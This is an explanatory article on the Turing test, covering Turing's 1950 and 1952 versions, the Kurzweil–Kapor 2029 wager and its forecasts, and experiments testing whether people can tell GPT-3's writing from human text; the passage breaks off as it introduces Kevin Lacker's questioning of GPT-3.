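# GPT-3, language models and the Turing test as a forecasting milestone

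## The Turing test, its versions and Turing's own forecasts

The Turing test is a text-only conversation game in which a machine tries to pass for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. The test took on practical interest in 2020, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that only predicted text but could write passable fiction, poetry, press releases, jokes and computer code. This raised the question of whether a larger program of the same kind would pass the test.

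Some people thought GPT-3 pointed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, though definitions differ. The philosopher David Chalmers speculated that it suggested a "mindless path" to AGI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, GPT-3 was not close to passing the test because it neither perceived nor acted, and it remained to be seen whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 could supply what was missing. The lack of perception and action is an odd reason for that verdict, since Turing's game is played entirely in typed text.

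The Turing test is useful to forecasters because it gives a clear result, whereas AGI is hard to date because people disagree about what would count. On 3 May 2020, the month OpenAI described GPT-3, Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus whether an AI would pass the version of the test set out in a well-known public wager. Metaculus (2022) also lists a question on how many years will separate a pass in a "silver" version of the test from the arrival of AGI. At one point the median answer of 41 forecasters was 1.33 years, which would make a pass a late milestone on the way to AGI. *Forecasting progress in language models* extended a trend line to "human-level" performance within a decade, with a warning that there was credible reason to doubt the result.

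### Language models and GPT-3

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. During training, the program assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability next time. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

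GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest language model before it, but was still trained to predict the next token. It drew attention for how far users could steer its output with a prompt, the text that the model continues. Given a few worked examples of a task, such as translation or arithmetic, GPT-3 often went on to do the next one without further training. Given the opening of an interview, it continued the interview. A text predictor can play Turing's game in the same way, with the conversation so far as the prompt and the continuation as its next reply. Later experimenters added a persona prompt, an instruction to adopt a particular human character and style.

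### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described the game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them questions and gets typewritten answers, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices can't be heard. At the end the interrogator must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and might describe a woman's haircut if asked about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can copy any protest she makes.

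A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly "as often" as in the game between a man and a woman, and he wrote that this question replaces "Can machines think?"

Read literally, the passage sets a pass criterion. The machine passes if interrogators are wrong at least as often when a machine plays against a human as when a man plays against a woman. A machine that fools interrogators in 30% of its games would fail if men posing as women succeed in 40% of theirs, but pass if the men succeed in only 20%. The threshold therefore has to be measured in an experiment with people. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, defends this reading against Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who calls the man–woman game a red herring. Almost nobody has scored a test this way. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, who ran both games with a language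 model in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), knew of no earlier experiment that had followed Turing's instructions.

A few commentators conclude that the machine must impersonate a woman. The text offers some support for this reading, but later in the paper Turing has a man play B. Copeland and the philosopher James Moor both defend the standard interpretation, in which the machine simply plays a human.

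Turing had the players communicate by typing because he wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Typed questions and answers could still cover almost any field of human endeavour. His specimen questions include a request for a sonnet, which the witness declines ("I never could write poetry"), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. To pass as human, a machine must sometimes answer slowly and make mistakes.

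Turing admitted that the test might weight the odds too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that should be called thinking yet converse nothing like a man. Failing the test is therefore little proof that a machine cannot think. Copeland reads Turing as holding that passing is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so the test cannot be a definition of thinking.

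The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing did not say how long the game should last, whether it needed a set duration, or how many games to play before judging the machine. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, infers from the game's shifting conditions that Turing meant it as a thought experiment and did not want people recruited for a practical contest. Gonçalves may be right about Turing's main purpose, but Turing did consider a practical version. He wrote that its conditions would be easy to satisfy, with a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they were right. He did not pursue it because he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then available.

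### The jury of 1952

Turing described a different version of the test in January 1952, in a discussion on BBC radio's Third Programme titled *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The other speakers were the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, each member of a jury questions a single hidden player and has to decide whether it is a human or a machine. The jurors should not be experts about machines. They may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's account of the broadcast in IEEE Spectrum, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The machine passes only if its pretence is "reasonably convincing", and Turing gave no figure for that.

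The machine version of the 1950 game is a three-party test: the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is the human. The 1952 game is a two-party test, in which the interrogator questions one witness and must say whether it is human. ("Witness" is Turing's own word for a player under questioning. Some contests call the interrogator a judge.)

The choice between a two-party and a three-party test affects what a score means. In a two-party test, the verdict depends heavily on how suspicious the judges are. Turing noted that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time, without proper consideration. A trusting jury would err the other way. In a three-party test, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so an interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, and general suspicion does not help. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language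 models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, add that the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of relying on an idea of how people talk. In their view, a machine that wins half of its three-party games is indistinguishable from a human in that setting, while one that does well in a two-party test might merely be easy to mistake for a human.

Forecasters often want a stricter test than either of these. Alongside Barnett's question, Metaculus has one about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. In an adversarial test, the judges seriously try to identify the machine and the human witnesses try to prove that they are human. Turing's 1950 game already included most of this, since B's whole task is to help the interrogator. Forecasters specify "adversarial" because in practice volunteers may chat idly or the human witnesses may give silly answers.

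### Two forecasts, fifty years and a hundred

In the most quoted sentence of his 1950 paper, Turing forecast that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He expected such a computer to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly six thousand times that of the Manchester machine he was then using. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 175 times that capacity even at one binary digit each. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

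In Turing's paper, five minutes and 30% wrong verdicts are the terms of his first forecast, but many later writers have mistaken them for the test's duration and pass mark. Turing states the game and its yardstick in the opening section. The forecast appears five sections later, where he sets out his own beliefs before answering his critics, and he goes on to defend the usefulness of conjectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the percentage and the time as adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. As the arithmetic above shows, a machine that fooled interrogators in 30% of games would fulfil the forecast but fail the test if men fooled them in 40% of the man–woman games.

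Turing probably regarded 30% after five minutes as a respectable showing, but that does not make it a rule for scoring the game. He introduces the forecast as his answer to the "more accurate form of the question", which was whether a computer could play the game satisfactorily, and Gonçalves reads the passage as a prediction that a machine would pass by the end of the century.

In the 1952 broadcast, Newman asked about a machine's prospects with "no questions barred", and Turing answered that it would be at least 100 years before one stood any chance, which means 2052 or later. Proudfoot cites this remark to argue that Turing's supposed expectation of a pass around 2000 is a myth. The two forecasts are compatible if the earlier one concerned only a limited success in five minutes and the later one a real pass. Turing may instead have grown more careful. Proudfoot's article quotes a BBC producer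 who met him in 1950 and suspected that the poor reception of his paper was making him "excessively cautious". The phrase "no questions barred" cannot explain the whole difference, because the 1950 game already allowed questions on almost any subject. The surviving remarks are not enough to tell which account is right.

No machine had come close to meeting Turing's five-minute forecast by 2000. Machines met it by the mid-2020s at the latest. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was given a persona prompt.

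### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, was the first program to make people wonder about the Turing test. It was much simpler than a language model and used hand-written rules to hold typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, applied the rule attached to that word, and often returned the sentence as a question with "my" changed to "your". If no keyword matched, it replied with a stock phrase. It learned nothing, yet people credited it with human qualities, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect.

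Weizenbaum called his experiment a striking form of Turing's test. Gonçalves concludes from it that people's attitudes to a talking machine depend on their own drives and assumptions as well as on what the machine does, and he therefore doubts that tests with human judges are worth running. That seems too strong, because it is easier to impress a user who has no reason for suspicion than to convince an interrogator who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine. Still, the effect does not disappear under questioning. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, interrogators chose ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s included as a weak opponent for comparison, over the real human 23% of the time, only seven points below a pass mark of 30%.

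The Loebner Prize was an annual contest, held from 1991 to 2019, in which judges tested chatbots. Temtsin and colleagues describe its three tiers. The bronze medal and a few thousand dollars went each year to the best chatbot entered, regardless of its quality. Silver came with $25,000 and required a program to fool half the judges in a three-party test. Gold came with $100,000 and required a program to pass a "Total Turing Test", which demanded a robot body as well as conversation. The organisers varied the length of the games between 5 and 25 minutes and never awarded silver or gold.

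The Loebner Prize's bronze medal shaped what people built, because entrants could win it with conversational tricks good enough to beat the other entrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records wide agreement that they aimed at nothing more. Unsubtle questions exposed all the programs of the 1990s as machines, and prominent researchers called the contest an embarrassment. The entrants' long run of failures is therefore weak evidence about what a serious effort might have achieved in those years.

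The best-known claim of a pass before language models came from a separate event in 2014, on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges, and news spread that a machine had passed the Turing test. The claim treated the 30% rate of wrong verdicts in Turing's 1950 forecast as a pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues object to using a prediction as a scoring rule. They also suspect that the persona made the judges more lenient, since judges may attribute a clumsy or ignorant answer to youth or a foreign language.

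The second complaint is weaker than the first by Turing's own standards, because he allowed the machine to use tricks and Proudfoot accepts that pretending to be a foreigner could be one of them. The small size of the trial is a more serious problem, because fooling a third of the judges at a single event is poor evidence of what would happen with an average interrogator. Other small trials had produced higher figures without persuading many people. A program called PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, so if 30% were the pass mark, it would have passed the test nine years ahead of Turing's forecast.

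## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager for 2029

People could argue over whether Eugene Goostman had passed because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a pass. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, had tried to avoid that problem twelve years earlier. In *Bet 1*, the first wager on the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term public bets, Long Bets, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

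Neither man thought Goostman came close. The Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter in 2014 whether the chatbot's performance settled the bet, and Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil published a transcript to show how poor the program was, and he expected many dubious claims before a program really passed.

### The rules

Kurzweil set out the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) after consulting Kapor. A committee of three settles the details: Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third member with a "middle ground" position whom the other two choose. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The committee appoints the judges and the human witnesses, writes their instructions and tries above all to prevent cheating.

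A trial involves three judges, one computer and three human witnesses, called foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. The rules do not specify how expert the judges must be, but they exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, even one outside the body. A judge therefore apparently could not use a chatbot to help identify the computer.

Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by instant messaging, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. Games in the San Diego experiments that GPT-4.5 passed lasted five minutes. The computer and the foils all try to seem human and may invent their life stories. Each conversation has a single witness, as in a two-party test, but the judges can compare all four candidates before they decide.

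A judge then labels each candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes only if it meets two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of the three ranks it receives, equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

An invented trial shows how these conditions work. Judges 1 and 2 decide that Chloe, a human foil, is the machine, and they label the computer human. Judge 3 identifies the computer correctly. They give these ranks:

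| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (foil) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben (foil) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe (foil) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Two of the three judges take the computer for a human, so it wins the vote. Its median rank of 2 equals Ben's and exceeds Chloe's, so it also meets the ranking condition and passes. If Judge 1 had found Ben slightly more human than the computer and swapped their ranks, Ben's median would have risen to 3 while the computer's stayed at 2. The computer would then have matched or beaten only Chloe, and it would have failed despite winning the vote.

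The ranking is the harder condition, even for a perfect imitator. If the judges can only guess, every order of the four candidates is equally likely. If each judge also labels the lowest-ranked candidate the machine, the computer has a 3/4 chance of being labelled human by each judge. It then has an 84% chance of winning the vote, but only a 9/16 chance, or about 56%, of also meeting the ranking condition.

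A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitator would have an 18% chance of success if it had to pass all three, 59% if it had to pass at least two, and 92% if it had to pass at least one. The committee would have to set the number, and its choice could decide the wager.

Repeated attempts help Kurzweil, because he needs only one pass before the end of 2029. He or another committee member can call for a session before the final one in 2029, but whoever calls it must find the money. The foundation may refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions.

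### Kapor's case

Kapor began by noting that the Turing test sets no limit on subject matter. A judge may ask about art, science, personal history or friendship, and draw unusual analogies between them. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both reward recall of facts. He found it much harder to imagine one that could match everything people do when they combine ideas in new ways.

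Kapor's main reason is that people learn mostly by living, through their bodies, senses and feelings, and he believes emotion shapes what they are able to think. A smart judge trying to expose a machine would ask about these things. Kapor understood Kurzweil to be planning for a machine to learn from scanned books. He replied that most knowledge of physical and emotional experience is tacit and can't be fully put into words, so it isn't in the books. He expected a machine that had absorbed a library to resemble an idiot savant, which a judge could easily tell from an ordinary person.

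Kapor's argument has a difficulty, because the test is conducted in text. If a foil can type an answer about the smell of a wet dog, that experience can be put into words, and other people have probably written similar words before. Knowledge that nobody can express will not help a foil either. Kapor's argument therefore depends on there being many things that people could express if asked but have seldom written down. Such things exist, and a judge with two hours can look for them. How often a machine would get them wrong is an empirical question that nobody could have settled in 2002.

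Kapor also pointed to the record of artificial intelligence. In the 1980s, enthusiasts promised that expert systems, programs built from specialists' knowledge, would match human experts in many professions. Investors put large sums into companies that then failed. He thought Kurzweil was repeating this over-optimism by treating the brain as a computer, much as earlier scientists had compared it to a telephone switchboard. Nobody knew whether thought was only information processing, and Kapor stressed that hormones, which regulate emotion, also affect thinking in ways scientists barely understood.

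### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 operations per second at each connection. He considered this figure conservatively high and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. Computing power had grown exponentially through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth when flat chips reached their limits.

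Kurzweil accepted that the software was the harder part. He proposed to reverse-engineer the brain by working out how each region operates and rebuilding it in a machine. By his count, scientists had already done this for two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and brain scanning was improving exponentially. He predicted that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the brain's connections from close up. He also argued that the brain's initial design could not be unmanageably complex, since the genome holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, and that the rest of the complexity comes from learning. Once engineers had copied the design, they would educate the machine, which could rapidly read all human literature and millions of websites.

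Kurzweil repeated this argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the AI Impacts summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he claimed that the resolution of brain-scanning tools doubles every year, that models of the brain follow closely behind the data, and that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil answered Kapor's objections in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002). He argued that machines will have bodies, real or virtual. He considered responding well to emotion the most complex thing people do, but argued that the brain does it, so engineers who understand the brain will be able to reproduce it. He thought hormones add little, because the endocrine system is far simpler and slower than the nervous system. He found Kapor's point about book learning the most compelling, and replied that machines would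 also learn by dealing with people and by observing human interactions online.

Kurzweil conceded that a machine would need to "surpass native human intelligence" to pass, because defending a fictional human history for hours is harder than telling the truth. He wrote that he was betting that one would.

Kurzweil's argument is weakest in the step from data to understanding. Better scanners produce more detailed pictures of the brain, but a trend in resolution doesn't show when anyone will know how the pictured circuits produce speech. Kurzweil had some examples of this understanding, including researcher Lloyd Watts's work on the brain's auditory regions, but explaining hearing is far from producing two hours of convincing conversation.

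### A right date by another route

Kurzweil may still win, but probably not in the way he described. He expected engineers to scan the brain and copy its regions, use that design to give a machine basic language skills, and then have the machine read everything. GPT-3 and its successors instead learned language directly from text, without a design copied from the brain. If such a model passes the test and wins Kurzweil the bet, the central step in his argument, copying the brain, will have been unnecessary.

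If a model passed two-hour interviews after learning mainly from text, the result would hurt Kapor's argument more than it would help Kurzweil's. Learning from text is very nearly the method that Kapor attributed to Kurzweil and called inadequate. The result would show that writing contains enough traces of bodily and emotional life to satisfy a determined judge.

Kurzweil would deserve some credit for more than the date. He was right that computing would keep getting cheaper, and training large language models depended on it. He also told Kapor that the core of human intelligence was pattern recognition and that future systems would organise themselves instead of following an expert's rules, which is a fair high-level description of a neural network. It is reasonable to extrapolate computing power and trust that somebody will find a use for it. But Kurzweil based his timing for the software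 on progress in brain research, and there is no obvious reason why that timetable should also fit language models, so the agreement in dates would be partly luck.

Kurzweil held that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than those behind human intelligence, could pass a properly designed Turing test. If a language model passed while still lacking much of what people can do, he would win the wager, but the result would count against that claim.

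### Forecasts of the outcome

Forecasters still disagree about the wager. The question that Barnett opened on Metaculus weeks before the GPT-3 paper stood at 85% on 30 October 2025, with 525 forecasters, and again on 9 November. Metaculus users had been far less optimistic on a related question in the first year after GPT-3. In February 2021 they expected a system that could pass a Turing test and three other tests to arrive in 2036, with a 50% range from 2029 to 2059, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). That target was harder than the wager's, so the forecast is only a rough indication of how optimistic they were.

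Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market where the price serves as a probability, are much less sure that Kurzweil will win. The main market on the wager, which Daniel Reeves created, stood at 58% in April 2025, according to Manifold's *AGI When?*, a page for a related market. It had slipped to 52% by November, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, and was at 54% with 985 traders on 10 June 2026, according to *Manifold Creator*, a list of Reeves's markets. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner.

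A Manifold market with the same wording as Barnett's question stood at only 55% in November 2025, so wording does not explain the gap of about thirty points. The two platforms attract different people and reward them differently. A Manifold trader who thinks the price is wrong has to tie up play money until the end of the decade to profit from the final result, which weakens the incentive to correct the price. On Metaculus, some of the 525 forecasts may be old. These explanations do not show which platform's estimate is better.

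GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games in 2025 seems to have had little effect on the forecast. An early description of the market in *AGI When?* put the Metaculus forecast at about 88%, slightly higher than it was in the autumn of 2025. One trader on the same page took the GPT-4.5 result as strong evidence that a machine could soon pass the full test. Another, who had tried the experiment online, was unimpressed by the other participants and did not consider it a high-quality test. A third agreed, and took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, human foils with doctorates in science or engineering, and hours for each interview.

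Much of the traders' doubt has little to do with machine intelligence. One trader argued that nobody will train a model to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. Developers do train their models to be honest, and a chatbot that admits to being a chatbot fails at once. But whoever calls for a session under the wager's rules also selects or provides the computer, so Kurzweil would not need a leading company to train a model to deceive. He could commission a modified version of a model whose parameters are public, or perhaps rely on a persona prompt, which was enough for GPT-4.5 in five-minute games. It is much less certain that a persona would hold up for two hours with each of three judges.

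A judge might also detect a model because its knowledge is too broad for one person. Few people can discuss tax law, Old Norse and organic chemistry in one sitting, and a judge could ask about all three. One answer is that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the machine was not "dumb enough". The trader who reported this answer rejected it. If Kapor's essay were the only evidence, I would have to agree with the trader, because the essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person exactly.

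Kurzweil's reply supports this, since he accepted that a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass. A sufficiently capable machine can also hide what it knows, as the witness does when asked to add two numbers in Turing's specimen dialogue.

Kurzweil's only other option would be to seek a change to the rules. The bettors may amend any that prove unfair or conflict with Turing's intent, which the rules describe as determining human-level intelligence. Kurzweil could argue that failing a machine for knowing too much conflicts with that intent. Kapor would have to agree to the change, unless one of the two men were unavailable and the decision fell to the committee.

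Someone also has to hold the test. One trader on Manifold thought nobody had planned one, and another replied that Long Bets appears committed to at least one in 2029. The rules support the reply, because they provide for a final session that year and let the foundation fill empty seats on the committee. Still, the organisers must find three judges and three foils who do not know each other, and hold at least 72 hours of interviews if the session has three full trials.

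A concession could make all this unnecessary. The published rules don't provide a procedure for conceding, but they don't forbid it. Traders have suggested that Kapor might concede if he came to believe machines were capable enough, or that Kurzweil might if nobody built a machine willing to deceive.

Kurzweil still holds to his date. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco on 7 April 2026, he predicted that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, though he granted that its definition may be vague, according to 이 (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, published in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. He is writing a book on the arrival of AGI for publication that year. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he went further, saying that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done". He was talking about merging brains with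 AI, not about the wager, and the remark is too loose to show that a computer could convince Kapor's judges.

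## GPT-3 in imitation tests

The wager requires two-hour interviews with judges who are trying to identify the machine. Experiments with GPT-3 were far less demanding, though some experimenters named theirs after Turing. Elkins and Chun (2020), in *Can GPT-3 Pass a Writer's Turing Test?*, used the name for a test of finished pieces of writing. One contributor to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a 2020 collection of short pieces, found it disconcerting that GPT-3 could produce a plausible interview with him. He thought the model seemed closer to passing the Turing test than earlier systems.

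Whether the experiments support that view depends on what the participants could do. In some, people read a finished text and decided whether a human or a machine had written it. In another, they compared several answers to the same question and tried to pick the human one. Both are passive tests, since participants can't influence what the machine writes. Turing's game is interactive because the interrogator questions a witness live and can base each question on the last answer.

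A machine can do very well in passive tests and still fail badly under questioning. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reply has a 5% chance of giving the machine away, independently of the others. Someone who reads one reply will catch the machine 5% of the time, and someone who reads twenty will catch it 64% of the time. An interrogator who finds a kind of question that exposes the machine 40% of the time can ask five such questions and catch it in 92% of games.

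### News articles and model size

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles from real ones. The experimenters took 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had eight models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Given only an opening line, GPT-3 often continued with replies, as if the line were a tweet, so the experimenters put three real news articles in the prompt first. Each model wrote five versions of every article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human original, so nobody could pick the best ones by hand.

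About 80 Americans per model took a quiz of 25 articles, about half written by journalists and the rest by the model. Participants rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct verdicts, excluding "I don't know" answers, so guessing would give 50%. To check that people were paying attention, the experimenters gave deliberately bad articles from a small model to another group, who scored 86%.

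| Model size (parameters) | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points as the models grew 1,400-fold. The decline was uneven, since readers found the 760-million-parameter model easier to detect than the one half its size. Readers also spent more time on the larger models' articles and still did worse. The confidence interval for GPT-3 includes 50%, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that readers could detect its articles better than chance.

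The result held for longer articles. The experimenters repeated the test with 12 Reuters stories and GPT-3 versions of about 500 words. They added comprehension questions and showed each article in three stages, 30 seconds apart, to encourage people to read closely. Accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the deliberately bad articles.

Extending the trend gives little reason to conclude that a somewhat larger model would pass the Turing test. GPT-3 had already brought readers almost to the level of guessing, so the measure had little room left to register further progress. Brown and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor at 50%, so extending it far enough would predict that readers do worse than guessing. That can happen if they find the machine's articles more convincing than the journalists'. Even that result would be little evidence of how a model answers questions.

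The article that fooled the most readers contradicts itself. It reports a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage, and readers judged it correctly only 12% of the time. It first describes the new denomination as "theologically and socially conservative", but then says that the opponents of stricter rules on gay clergy and weddings are leaving to found it. A passive test can miss such a contradiction. An interrogator could have asked which side was leaving, but readers had no way to ask questions. The experimenters also told readers not to look anything up, although they themselves listed factual errors among the signs of a machine-written article.

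### Untrained and trained readers

Perhaps the readers did not know what to look for. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) examined this in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* by comparing untrained readers with readers given a short lesson. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and tested them on stories, local news and recipes. Each of 780 untrained participants judged five texts, some by people and some by either GPT-3 or its smaller predecessor, GPT-2. The experimenters cut most texts off soon after 100 words.

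Participants judged GPT-2's texts correctly 57.9% of the time. For GPT-3, accuracy was 49.9%, indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Participants were about as confident in their judgments with GPT-3 as with GPT-2.

Participants' explanations help explain this. In a sample of 150 comments, nearly twice as many remarks concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, as concerned content, but form is a poor way to identify a model that writes fluently. One participant wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Participants also cited the same features as evidence both for and against human authorship. In one of GPT-3's stories, a pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son, and a participant took this for a personal touch that a machine would not understand.

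Participants judged about two thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 groups to be human, so a score based on how often the machine fools people is informative only when compared with the results for human writers. The published figures for stories imply that participants called about 64% of GPT-3's stories human, more than twice the 30% that some people treat as Turing's pass mark. The figures also imply that participants called only about 60% of the human stories human, which shows that they could not tell the difference. However, the human stories set a low standard, since they came from Reddit comments that nobody had filtered for quality.

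Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new participants one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 task:

- Written instructions told participants to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice texts came with the correct answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- Three pairs of texts let participants compare a human and a machine version from the same prompt. Accuracy was 53%.

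Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Participants who saw the practice texts did pay more attention to content, with half of their comments about it instead of a quarter.

These results leave open whether people can learn to detect machine text, because the lessons were very short and each participant judged only five texts afterwards. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trained evaluators were right about GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, although the set-up and the model differed. Their own results establish that an "average person" can be a weak judge of short texts. Turing's forecast was also about average interrogators, but he gave them five minutes to ask questions.

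In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowd workers rated GPT-3's stories as good as human ones in one collection and better in two others. In one of those two, built from news stories, GPT-3 seemed to be copying details from real reports, so a high rating is not necessarily a sign of inventiveness. Copying would also be unreliable in conversation, where an interrogator can ask for something that nobody has written down.

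### Picking out Daniel Dennett

In a harder kind of passive test, a machine must imitate a particular person in front of people who know that person's work. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, did this with the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3, changing its parameters by training it further on chosen texts, and nicknamed the resulting model DigiDan. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's (2025) retrospective, *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, the texts included 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles.

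The experimenters asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. For each question, they collected one answer from Dennett and four from the model, without selecting the model's best answers. Participants saw the five answers together and had to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that 25 experts on Dennett picked out his answers from the machine's 51% of the time, well below the 80% the experimenters had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well as the experts, at 48%, while ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

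These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 52% for news articles, because the chance level is lower here. Suppose that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses blindly among the five. Experts would then have to recognise it about 39% of the time to score 51%. If they were choosing between Dennett's answer and only one machine answer, the same experts would be right about 69% of the time. This model is crude, and the 69% would be higher if experts could often rule out some of the answers without being sure of the right one. Either way, the experts were much better at detecting the machine than Brown's or Clark's participants, but still made many mistakes.

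The gap between experts and ordinary participants is probably the most useful finding for a real Turing test. Experts were considerably better at telling apart the same answers that ordinary people could hardly distinguish. A test's result can therefore depend heavily on who the judges are, and the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor wager don't specify how expert they must be.

The experimenters said that this was not a Turing test. Participants could not ask Dennett or the model to explain or defend an answer, as they could in a live game, and a short paragraph in a familiar style is much easier to produce than a consistent position under challenge. The task also rewarded resemblance to Dennett's published views. Schwitzgebel says that DigiDan arguably expressed those views more faithfully than Dennett did on one question. An expert who chose the machine's answer to that question was wrong despite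 having a reasonable idea of what Dennett thought.

### Lacker's questions

In July 2020, the software engineer Kevin Lacker questioned GPT-3 directly and published the results as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used a standard question-and-answer prompt suggested by OpenAI, which contained five factual questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, each with a correct answer in a full sentence. Lacker added his own questions after these, and GPT-3 continued the text.

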